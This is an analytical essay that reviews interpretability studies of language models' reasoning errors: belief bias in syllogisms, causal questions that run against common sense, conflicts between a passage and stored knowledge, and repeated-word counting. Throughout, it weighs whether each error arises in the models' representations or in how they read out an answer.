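Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 possible combinations of premises, filled in with ten sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions were true and half were false. The models answered "valid" or "invalid", either directly or after reasoning step by step. In a separate task, the models saw 1,056 conclusions without premises and labeled each one "true" or "false".

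The study measures the content effect by averaging two accuracy gaps. The first is how much better a model does on valid arguments when the conclusion is true rather than false, and the second is how much better it does on invalid arguments when the conclusion is false rather than true. The average is 0 if plausibility has no influence and 1 if it decides every answer. A model that always answers "invalid" scores 0, so an overall lean toward one answer does not count as belief bias.

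| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.095 | 0.213 |

Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 after step-by-step reasoning.

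To find out how the models represent the two judgments, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last position before the answer. For each layer, they computed a validity vector by taking the average state for arguments the model labeled valid and subtracting the average for those it labeled invalid. They computed the plausibility vector in the same way from the "true" and "false" answers in the other task. Both vectors therefore reflect the model's answers, including its mistakes.

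They then added or subtracted each vector to push the model away from the answer it was about to give. This flipped nearly every verdict in late layers and almost none in early layers. They compared the two vectors only in layers where steering flipped more than 75% of verdicts. For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine between the two vectors ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. For comparison, they built vectors for two unrelated judgments, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. Their cosines with the validity vector ranged from −0.17 to 0.13. The task about broader terms used the same ten sets of words, so shared subject matter does not explain the similarity.

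### Represented, but not separately

A model can represent two properties clearly even when their vectors point in partly the same direction. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of two parts. The validity part is (1, 0) for valid arguments and (−1, 0) for invalid ones. The plausibility part is (1.2, 1.6) for plausible conclusions and (−1.2, −1.6) for implausible ones. The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, close to the value Bertolazzi and colleagues found.

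| Argument | Hidden state | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Valid, implausible | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 1 |
| Invalid, plausible | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −1 |
| Invalid, implausible | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −1 |

If positive scores mean "valid", a readout along the validity direction gets both conflicting cases wrong, which is a content effect. A readout with weights (1, −0.75) subtracts the contribution of plausibility and gets all four cases right. So this model represents validity, and a linear probe could recover it perfectly, but the model does not represent it separately from plausibility, because any change in plausibility also moves the state along the validity direction.

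The overlap does make valid and invalid arguments harder to tell apart, because subtracting plausibility adds noise from the second number. If both numbers are equally noisy, the arguments end up 20% less distinct than they would be with the two directions at right angles. But a cosine of 0.6 leaves most of the information intact, so large errors also require a readout that fails to correct for the overlap. The finding therefore limits the readout account without fully replacing it.

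### How well similarity predicts the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested whether models with more similar validity and plausibility vectors also have larger content effects, using 57 combinations of model, prompt wording and answering style. For a given answering style, an increase of 0.1 in the cosine similarity between the vectors was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.101.

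Answering style mattered more than cosine similarity. At equal similarity, the content effect was 0.188 higher for direct answers than for step-by-step ones. By the same regression, similarity would have to change by about 0.34 to make that much difference, which is twice its full range of 0.48 to 0.64.

Yet step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity of the vectors (p = 0.625), so overlap between the vectors can't be enough to cause the bias. In the toy example, if reasoning triples the validity part, the scores for the two conflicting cases become 1.8 and −1.8, and the simple readout gets both right. The cosine is still 0.6, because only the length of the validity part has changed. Bertolazzi and colleagues did find that the hidden states for different verdicts formed more clearly separated groups after step-by-step reasoning.

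Part of the correlation may also come from how the vectors were built. The accuracies in the table imply that about two thirds of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The validity vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, so it would include some plausibility even if the model represented the two properties separately. This effect would be larger in more biased models, which is the pattern in the regression. It probably doesn't explain most of the similarity, which stayed high after step-by-step reasoning, when the two groups were much better balanced in plausibility. Building the vectors from the true labels would remove the problem.

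### Steering one judgment with the other's vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues also ran a causal test, adding the plausibility vector while the models judged validity and the validity vector while they judged plausibility. Each vector flipped many verdicts in the other task. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where this worked more than 75% of the time, and in Qwen3-4B the success rate reached about 50%.

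This confirms that moving a state in the plausibility direction can change a verdict about logic. However, some effect was already to be expected from the similarity of the two vectors. Because their cosine is 0.6, adding the plausibility vector also moves the state along the validity vector, by 60% of the plausibility vector's length.

To reduce the bias, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state over all plausibility questions from the average over all validity questions. They added 1.5 times this difference to the hidden states while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the correction mostly replaced biased errors with other errors. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The article also gives 96.70% as this model's accuracy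 with step-by-step reasoning, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

Bertolazzi and colleagues regard the repair as further evidence that the bias comes from entangled representations. But they added the same vector for every argument. As with a shifted threshold, any gain in accuracy must therefore have come from information the model already had but didn't use, as the readout account predicts.

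Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also attribute reasoning errors to the way signals travel through the model rather than to its ability to represent logic. They trained small networks to take the hidden state for a syllogism about something concrete, such as flowers, and predict the state for a version with letters in place of the nouns, then blended the prediction into the model's middle layers. Their main score multiplies accuracy by one minus the belief bias. Averaged over six models, the score rose from 58.1% to 97.0% with this method, but reached only 72.0% with prompting for step-by-step reasoning. For Mistral-7B, step-by-step prompting raised the score only from 30.2% to 34.3%.

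These gains don't show where the bias arises. The training pulled each prediction toward an abstract argument of the same validity and away from one of the opposite validity, so the added networks may have learned to classify the arguments and pass the result to the model. The examples covered only 24 logical forms. Maraia and colleagues balanced the training and test sets by validity rather than holding out some forms for the test, so the training set probably included nearly every form.

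Russin and colleagues found evidence that belief and logic rely on separate parts of a network. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in which one direction of the hidden states encoded a familiar ordering. Erasing that direction removed the bias on reversed lists but left accuracy after step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Disabling two attention heads that read the relations in the prompt sharply reduced accuracy after reasoning but left familiar comparisons unharmed. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that researchers have also found a reasoning circuit for syllogisms that takes in belief from additional attention heads. If so, belief and logic start out separate and mix before the model answers.

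### Validity or the coming answer?

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured at the last position, in layers where steering flips nearly every verdict. The model may already have computed its answer there, so a vector built from its own verdicts could represent "about to answer valid" rather than "the conclusion follows from the premises".

Part of the similarity may come from the answer words, and so lie in the readout. "Valid" and "true" have related meanings, as do "invalid" and "false", so the model probably prepares to produce them in similar ways. The control tasks used less closely related answers, such as "hypernym", a technical word for a broader term. This would also explain why the similarity stayed the same after step-by-step reasoning, since the answer words did not change.

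A model can also change its verdicts without reassessing the arguments. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained short sequences of vectors that turn a model's correct verdicts into wrong ones when placed before a prompt. With Qwen3.6-35B, they flipped 72% to 90% of the targeted verdicts when the wording or the prompt was new. The vectors biased the model toward the meaning of one answer, and it gave that answer to nearly every argument. A bias toward the letter A or B couldn't explain the result, because Chen varied which letter stood for which answer. Steering with a validity vector could work in the same way.

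To test this, researchers could build the vectors in middle layers from true labels, and have the models answer with letters whose meanings change from question to question. If validity and plausibility still overlapped, the confusion would be in the representation of the arguments. So far, the study shows an overlap close to the output, which may have arisen there or earlier.

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that training data cause the confusion, but they did not test this. Most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so a model rarely sees a valid argument for a false conclusion. The association between validity and truth would then be a prior that varies from argument to argument.

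### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have long had a similar disagreement about human belief bias, but without being able to examine people's internal representations. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. Believable conclusions seemed to have stopped people from reasoning.

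Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that such comparisons of percentages are misleading. They asked people how confident they were in each verdict, then plotted the share of valid arguments accepted against the share of invalid ones at each level of confidence. The points formed curves, as signal detection theory predicts, and the curves for believable and unbelievable conclusions were nearly the same. People seemed equally able to tell valid from invalid arguments in both cases, but more willing to say "valid" when the conclusion was believable. Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the points form a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", and that belief bias is more than a shift in willingness to say "valid".

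*A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2017) shows why the choice of measure matters. In its first experiment, participants accepted 83% of valid and 56% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 71% and 37% with unbelievable ones. The gap between valid and invalid arguments is 27 points for believable conclusions and 34 for unbelievable ones, which suggests better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions. The d′ values are closer, at 0.80 and 0.89.

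*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies with 993 participants. Believability did not generally change how well people separated valid from invalid arguments, although the effect varied with reasoning ability. But they point out that two explanations fit the responses equally well. People may lower their threshold for accepting believable conclusions, which would correspond to a readout error in a language model. Or believable conclusions may make valid and invalid arguments alike seem stronger, which would correspond to an error in the model's representation.

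To test whether believable arguments seem stronger or people just set a lower threshold for accepting them, Stephens and colleagues showed one group only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. If believable arguments merely seemed stronger, they reasoned, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the bias would disappear. But the bias remained, with the believable group accepting 58% of invalid arguments and the other group 34%. This favours a shift of threshold only if people do adjust their threshold to the material. If they kept a fixed threshold, believable arguments that seemed stronger would produce the same result.

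Plausibility seems to affect how well these language models separate valid from invalid arguments, as well as where they set the threshold. For Qwen3-14B's direct answers, the accuracies in the table give a d′ of 3.26 and a criterion of −0.30 for plausible conclusions, against 2.17 and 0.81 for implausible ones. The model was less willing to call an argument with an implausible conclusion valid, and it was also worse at telling which of those arguments were valid. For the six models whose published rates allow the calculation, d′ for direct answers was between 0.1 and 1.1 higher with plausible conclusions. However, estimates from rates so close to 0% and 100% are imprecise, and the two sets of arguments may differ in difficulty.

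### Shared words and shared meaning

Similarity between the hidden states of whole sentences is an even less reliable guide to what a model will confuse. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared sets of three sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and a distractor that used many of the original's words but meant something else. A layer passed if the hidden states of the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the distractor.

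In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, shared words led to failures throughout the network, though less often in the later layers. On one of the two datasets, states from the last position did consistently worse than averages over all positions. Even models trained to turn sentences into vectors struggled when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

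Logic often depends on such changes, as in the role swaps of the earlier logic task. A probe could still distinguish the valid conclusions from the invalid ones there, so high similarity between two sentences doesn't mean the model no longer represents the difference between them.

The vectors for validity and plausibility avoid much of this problem. Each is a difference between two averages, so words that are equally common in both groups cancel out, but words that are more common with one verdict still affect the vector. For example, if conclusions beginning with "no" received both more "invalid" and more "false" verdicts, that word would contribute to both vectors and make them more similar.

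## Causal questions whose evidence contradicts common sense

A question about cause and effect may require a model to reason from a story instead of from real-world facts. If the story says that smoking prevents lung cancer, the correct answer is that smoking lowers the chance of lung cancer. A model that answers from real-world facts will get this wrong, just as it may reject a valid syllogism because the conclusion is false.

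*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) argues that when a story contradicts common sense, language models often represent the answer the story supports but give the commonsense one. This would be a clear case of a prior causing a readout error. The study shows that a probe can identify which event in a story affects which. But its figures do not show that the models represented the right answers, and most of the wrong answers do not follow common sense.

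### The items and the probe

The stories come from CLadder, a program that Jin and colleagues released in 2023 to generate causal questions. According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), the program picks a set of causal links and probabilities, turns them into an English story with a yes-or-no question, and computes the right answer from the probabilities. Commonsense items agree with everyday knowledge, anti-commonsense items contradict it, and nonsense items use invented words.

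Ding and Zhang tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They paired each question about whether one event causes another with the reverse question. Using only commonsense items, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last position of the prompt to tell the two directions apart. They then applied the frozen probe to 80 anti-commonsense items, where a probe that had only learned which claims sound true should fail.

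The probe's accuracy was at least 0.969 for every model, while the accuracy of the models' yes-or-no answers ranged from 0.350 to 0.525. For a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer, the probe gave "yes", the answer the story supports, but Qwen2.5-7B answered "no". A large gap remained in the largest model, which had a probe accuracy of 1.000 and an answer accuracy of 0.500, compared with 0.969 and 0.350 for the smallest.

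Several checks support the probe. Its accuracy was still at least 0.919 at two layers fixed in advance, so the result does not depend on picking the best layer. Probes trained on random labels reached only 0.64 to 0.69. The logit lens gave a balanced accuracy of at most 0.583.

### What the probe recovers

However, the two headline accuracies seem to measure different things. The probe predicts the direction of the question. It was trained on 160 questions, 80 in each direction, and its test accuracy of 0.994 corresponds to 159 correct out of 160, a score that is impossible on a test of 80 questions. The answer accuracy comes from 80 questions, and "yes" was the right answer to 38 of them. Those questions cannot all have asked whether the story's cause produces its effect, because when Ding and Zhang later asked that about the same items, "yes" was right for all 80.

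So the probe can succeed by detecting the order in which a question names the two events, without any information about whether the correct answer to the original question is yes or no. Ding and Zhang acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the label is "partly confounded with question format". A text-only baseline that uses the order in which the story and the question mention the events would show how much of the probe's accuracy that order could explain.

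The story and common sense can imply the same causal direction even when they differ on whether the cause promotes or prevents the effect. For example, smoking acts on lung cancer whether it promotes the disease or prevents it. It is therefore unsurprising that a probe for direction trained on questions where common sense is right still works on questions where it is wrong.

One could test whether the models had the right answers by training a probe on the answers themselves and comparing it with the answer margin. A high AUC for the margin would point to a threshold offset, as it did for Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task. Ding and Zhang have released the yes and no probabilities for each item, so anyone could calculate this AUC.

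### Errors that do not follow common sense

If common sense overrode the evidence every time, a model would get nearly all of these items wrong, because the right answer always contradicts common sense. An accuracy near 0.5 needs a different explanation. Ding and Zhang report each model's accuracy and its share of yes answers, which together are enough to work out how often it said yes in each group of items. (The accuracies come from a validity check and differ slightly from the main results for some models.)

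| | "Yes" when yes was right (38 items) | "Yes" when no was right (42 items) |
|---|---|---|
| *Always following the story* | 100% | 0% |
| *Always following common sense* | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 29% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 95% |
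| DeepSeek-7B | 100% | 100% |

Most of the models answered yes about equally often whether or not yes was right. Seven of the nine leaned towards yes, two of them on every item, and Qwen2.5-32B leaned towards no. These are biases towards one answer, regardless of what the story or common sense suggests. Only the smallest model clearly leaned towards the common-sense answer, and with nine models, one such result could be chance.

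A model that relies on common sense should do very well on the commonsense items, but Qwen2.5-7B got only 53.7% of them right, compared with 50.0% of the anti-commonsense items, a difference of three items out of 80. The version without post-training scored 53.7% and 48.7%.

Small models also struggled with ordinary CLadder questions in other studies. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports accuracies of 49% to 62% for Qwen2.5-7B on commonsense items, depending on question type. Clarke and colleagues report 52.1% for Qwen2.5-3B. These models may not have worked out the answers, in which case there was no correct answer for a prior to override.

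Familiar associations do have some influence, though. Yu and Zhou replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders such as X1 and X2, leaving the causal links and probabilities unchanged. On questions about interventions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 52.0%. Averaged over models, accuracy fell by 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for stories about smoking, but rose by 9 for stories about water. If associations help when they favor the right answer, they should lower accuracy when the evidence contradicts them. With 80 items per group, Ding and Zhang could easily have missed a ten-point effect.

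The effect seems to be gone in stronger models, at least on this benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, scored 95.2% on CLadder's anti-commonsense items and 94.7% on newly generated ordinary ones. But Clarke and colleagues caution against crediting this to causal reasoning. A random forest, a simple classifier, reached 87% using surface features such as the length of the question and whether the first probability exceeds the second. A model that uses such shortcuts would also be unaffected by whether a story makes sense.

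### The ladder of answer formats

Ding and Zhang's main evidence that the readout is at fault comes from asking about the same 80 items in different formats:

| Format | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no: did one event cause the other? | 0.263 | 0.688 |
| "Bridge" question, answered in free form | 0.588 | 0.887 |
| Question about an arrow between the events | 0.713 | 0.975 |
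| Choice between two arrows, labelled A and B | 0.988 | 1.000 |

They conclude that the models represent the causal direction correctly and lose it only when they must answer yes or no in words. The scores are hard to interpret, however, because the right answer was "yes" in every plain question and option A in every choice between arrows. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 1.000 on the bottom rung of the ladder.

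A general bias toward the letter A probably doesn't explain the top score, because Qwen2.5-7B chose A only about 38% of the time when option A was "Yes, c causes e" and option B was "No, c does not cause e". The model therefore seems to have recognised the arrow, although swapping the order of the two arrows would test this better.

The low score for the plain question may come from the ambiguity of "causes" rather than from any failure. If a story says that smoking prevents lung cancer, "no" is a sensible answer to whether smoking causes lung cancer. The scoring counts "no" as wrong because the story contains a causal link from smoking to cancer. An arrow avoids this ambiguity because it stands for any effect, harmful or protective.

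Wording also changed the model's general tendency to answer yes. Qwen2.5-7B answered yes to 70% of the original CLadder questions but to only 26% of the plain questions about the same stories. In a version that asked about a "real" cause, the rate was 11%, and examples with written-out reasoning raised it to 79%. Since yes was always the right answer, better reasoning and a stronger tendency to answer yes would both raise the score. To separate the two, half the questions would need "no" as the right answer.

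### Erasing, moving and replacing

Ding and Zhang then ran three interventions on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. They extracted the main direction of the differences between the hidden states of paired commonsense questions.

Erasing this direction made the model's outputs for 30 pairs of questions almost identical. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, fell by 96% from 0.172. Erasing a direction built the same way from nonsense items reduced it by 32%, and erasing a random direction made almost no difference.

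By contrast, moving items along the direction did not correct the answers. Ding and Zhang set each anti-commonsense item's position along it to the average for commonsense items, or to two standard deviations beyond that average, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of 50%.

Replacing the whole last-layer state had a much larger effect. For 42 items that the model got wrong, substituting the state from a commonsense item that it got right corrected 24 (57%).

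All three results can be true together. Suppose a question has an answer margin of 3 in favour of yes and its reversed partner has a margin of 1. If yes and no are the only possible answers, the divergence between the two outputs is 0.17, about the average in the study, but the answer to both is yes. Erasing the direction that separates the two questions could leave both margins at 2 and reduce the divergence to zero. Moving the first question's state along that direction until it matches its partner lowers the margin from 3 to 1, so the answer is still yes. Replacing the whole state transfers the other item's entire margin, including any general lean towards yes or no.

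The first result is good evidence that this direction carries the difference between paired questions to the output. It is weaker evidence about the errors. The attempt to change the answers moved all 80 items to the same position along the direction, so it added no information about which items need a yes. Ding and Zhang treat the result as inconclusive, given the sample size and the size of the shift.

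The 57% is easier to misread because the model computes its answer from this one state in the last layer, so after the replacement it gives the donor's answer. The model initially got all 42 items wrong, and only two answers were available, so any donor with the opposite answer corrects the error. Even states from randomly chosen other items corrected 31%. The matched donors may have done better only because they more often had the opposite answer. Replacing a state in the middle layers would be more informative about how the model uses causal information, because later layers would still combine the copied state with the recipient's own story.

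### Controls where the model answers correctly

Because the label is confounded, Ding and Zhang base their claim about the probe mainly on a separate set of controlled items, made up of six families of 24. These include stories in which one event causes another, both share a common cause, or the two merely occur together. In some items the wording contradicts the evidence, for instance by using "cause" where there is no causal link.

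For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe classified every item correctly. The model also answered every item correctly, with yes for all the stories with a direct causal link and no for all the others. Mistral-7B did the same. These controls are good evidence that the models can distinguish causation from association. They also show that the models can express the distinction when asked a plain yes-or-no question, which is hard to reconcile with a general failure of the verbal answer.

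Two of the story families have matched wording and differ only in what the story says about an intervention. When Ding and Zhang left both out of the probe's training, its accuracy on the matched stories with a direct link fell to 2 out of 24, while the model still answered all of them correctly. The probe had evidently learned something other than what the model used to answer.

The probe's dependence on wording supports the same conclusion. Ding and Zhang wrote the anti-commonsense questions in five versions, including a passive one and a Chinese one. Probes trained and tested on the same version scored at least 0.95. Probes trained on one version and tested on another averaged 0.672, and some did no better than guessing. A probe for an abstract causal relation should score about the same whether the sentence is active or passive.

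Transfer to another benchmark, CounterBench, whose stories use invented words, was better at some layers. A probe trained on CLadder scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two sets of CounterBench questions at layer 24, but 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16. Ding and Zhang picked layer 24 after seeing the results.

### Measuring the pull of stored knowledge

Studies that compare the same task with and without a conflict give better evidence that prior knowledge influences models' answers. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, told models to assume one causal claim and asked about another. When the assumption agreed with what the models knew, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right 90% to 100% of the time. When it contradicted their knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%. In one such conflict, the models had to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand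 and then say whether rain promotes the growth of cacti.

Accuracy fell to between 60% and 75% even with new assumptions that did not contradict common sense, such as rain causing a boy named Timmy to eat vegetables. A large part of the drop therefore comes from having to combine an assumption with stored knowledge, and the rest comes from the contradiction. The study measured only answers for these models, so it cannot show where inside them the error arises.

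*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measures the margin by which a model prefers the right answer to a tempting wrong one. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor", with "hospital" as the tempting wrong answer. A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with no strong associations. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the margin of "forest" over "hospital" was 16.6 in the control and 8.0 with "doctor". The familiar meaning halved the margin, but "forest" was still about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", so counting right and wrong answers would have missed the effect.

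All 11 models showed such a loss on average. If prior and evidence just added up, each extra unit of preference for "hospital" would reduce the margin by one unit. The measured reduction was about 0.11 units, so the definition seems to suppress most of the prior. For redefinitions that reverse a meaning, such as "small" meaning "big", the strength of the prior made no clear difference.

Wang used those reversals to look for where the margin was lost, by copying hidden states from the control prompt into the conflicting one. In five small models, restoring the states at the redefined word and at its later appearance in the question recovered 59% to 89% of the lost margin. This is partly expected, since the two prompts have different words at those positions. Restoring the state at the new meaning ("big") as well raised the recovery to between 92% and 106%, even though that word is the same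 in both prompts. The old meaning of "small" had apparently changed how the model represented "big". At least part of this error therefore arises in the representation, before the model reaches the question.

When a passage contradicts a fact the model has stored, errors look more like a problem of selecting between the two. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models passages with false claims, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They computed the average difference between hidden states for questions with and without such a passage, then added a multiple of that difference to the hidden states at one layer. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the share of answers that followed stored knowledge from 32.8% to 80.9%, so the true answers must still have been available when the model repeated the false ones. Applying the change in the opposite direction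 made the model follow the passages more often.

Such steering can push hidden states beyond the values they normally take, so it doesn't show how the model chooses on its own. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) instead swapped naturally occurring values between prompts. The prompts either stated that the grass is "definitely purple" or reported this as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim in 90% of the confident prompts and 14% of the rumours. Swapping the two prompts' values along one direction in each of eight layers closed 68% of that gap. The figure was 56% for a Llama model and 30% for an OLMo model. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect.

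Changing a single layer had a much smaller effect. Shih and colleagues also tested directions learned from facts about countries on facts about US states, and vice versa. The directions distinguished confident claims from rumours almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995 at every layer. Yet swapping values along them at any one layer changed the model's choices by less than 4 percentage points. Models may spread such a signal over many layers, so the failure of Ding and Zhang's single-layer edit is only weak evidence that a direction does not affect the answer.

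## Counting repeated words

Counting avoids the ambiguity of a word like "causes" because anyone can check the answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list that repeated "apple" ten times and asked how many times the word appeared. Three gave a wrong number, although probes could recover a nearly exact count from their hidden states. Venkatesh concluded that the models represent the count correctly until a late block overwrites it.

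The experiments only partly support this. In one model, a late block seems to override a better answer, but the probes may have recovered the length of the list rather than the number of apples.

### Fixed wrong answers

The prompts separated the words with spaces and asked for only an integer as the answer. In one variant, "banana" replaced the fifth "apple", so the right answer was nine. Another listed ten different words and asked how many there were.

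| | Ten apples | Ten apples, with commas | Nine apples, one banana | Ten different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Right answer* | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Each word in these lists is a single token, so the tokenizer can't have caused the errors. Venkatesh ran every prompt ten times but always chose the most likely token, so the ten runs were identical and the result in each cell comes from one prompt.

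The wrong numbers barely depend on the list's length. Llama-3.2-1B gave 8 at every length tested from 8 to 15, and Llama-3.2-3B gave 14 for lists of ten to about thirty apples. These default answers are priors, but they depend on the format. In Llama-3.2-3B, separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars changed the answer from 14 to 10. Two of four rewordings of the question also changed it to 10, and the other two changed it to 8. In Llama-3.2-1B, no separator helped, and lists of "cat", "the" or "X" also got 8. However, a list of ten 1s or ten 0s got the correct 10, and a list of ten 7s got 9. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B conflict, since it was right with commas in the main experiment but no separator helped in a follow-up.

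All of these variations used ten items, so they can't show whether a comma lets the model count or just switches it to another default answer that happens to be 10. Repeating them with seven or thirteen items would settle this.

### Count or length

For each layer, Venkatesh trained a linear probe to predict the number of words from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. At the layers where the wrong answers became established, R², the share of the variation in the true numbers that the predictions account for, was 0.997 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.977 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B. The lists had 3 to 15 words, so these scores correspond to typical errors of about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 words, and rounding the predictions would nearly always give the right number only for Llama-3.2-1B.

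The lists consisted of one repeated word, so the number of apples always equaled the length of the list, and each extra apple moved the end of the prompt one position later. A probe that reads only this position would score as well as one that reads a count of apples. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was already above 0.99 after the first layer, which fits a simple cue like length at least as well as a computed count.

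The banana list has ten words, nine of them "apple", so the count of the repeated word differs from the length of the list. But Venkatesh ran no probes on lists with an odd word out. A second set of probes used lists of different words, where the right answer is again the length.

The larger Qwen models may rely partly on the length of the list. Qwen2.5-3B counted ten apples correctly but also answered 10 when one of them was a banana. (The main results give 8 for Qwen2.5-7B, but a follow-up implies that it also answered 10.) A single banana changed the answer from 10 at only three of the ten positions. In 10 of its 36 layers, Qwen2.5-3B gave the banana two to four times as much attention as the average apple, and Venkatesh infers that it detected the odd word but failed to correct the count. But the extra attention doesn't show that the model ever represented the number nine, and a model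 that mostly reports the length of the list would make the same mistake. Both models must use more than length, since they answered 0 when every word was "banana".

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested whether six larger open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, represent the count of an item separately from the length of the list. They mixed a target item with other items and varied the number of targets and the list length independently. Separate probes recovered both quantities, and the absolute cosine between the two probe directions ranged from 0.01 to 0.42. So models can represent a count apart from length, but not very exactly. The probes' predictions were within one of the true count 43% to 86% of the time and exactly right only 19% to 29% of the time. Three of the six models gave the exact count more often than their probes did.

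Probes that Dai and Fan trained on lists of identical items failed on the mixed lists, as we would expect if such probes learn something other than a general count. Venkatesh's probes are of the same kind.

The number a probe can read at the last position also seems to have little effect on the answer. When Dai and Fan moved that hidden state along the probe's direction, the answers almost never changed. Shifting the running count at every list item in the middle layers did change the answers in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each shift of one item. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, also found that individual items carry a running count, which can be transferred from one context to another.

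### From layer 12 to layer 16

In each layer of these models, attention is followed by a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Venkatesh used the logit lens to find which number ranked highest before and after each of the two. For ten apples, the last five layers of Llama-3.2-1B gave:

| Layer | Entering the layer | After attention | After the MLP |
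|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Up to layer 12 the top-ranked token isn't a number, so the first row means little. The MLP in layer 14 then replaces 12 with 8 as the top-ranked token, and 8 stays there. The correct answer, 10, is among the top five tokens from layer 14 onward but never ranks first. In the other two failing models, the block that settles the wrong answer is in layer 26 of 28 (Llama-3.2-3B) and layer 24 of 28 (Qwen2.5-1.5B), so the blocks in all three models are at 85% to 93% of the network's depth.

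The number entering layer 14 was 12 at every list length tested from 7 to 15. If this block overwrote a correct count, that number should have matched the length of the list. The constant 12 supports Venkatesh's claim that the block responds to the list's format rather than its length. But it is evidence against the idea that the model had already computed the correct count, because the block replaced another wrong number except when the list had twelve words.

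In Llama-3.2-3B, the error looks more like overwriting. For ten apples, 10 is the top-ranked number in layers 24 and 25, and then the MLP in layer 26 puts 14 back on top. However, 10 also ranks first for lists of eleven and twelve, so it is correct for ten only by coincidence. The top-ranked number does vary for shorter lists, where it is 6 for seven apples and 8 for nine.

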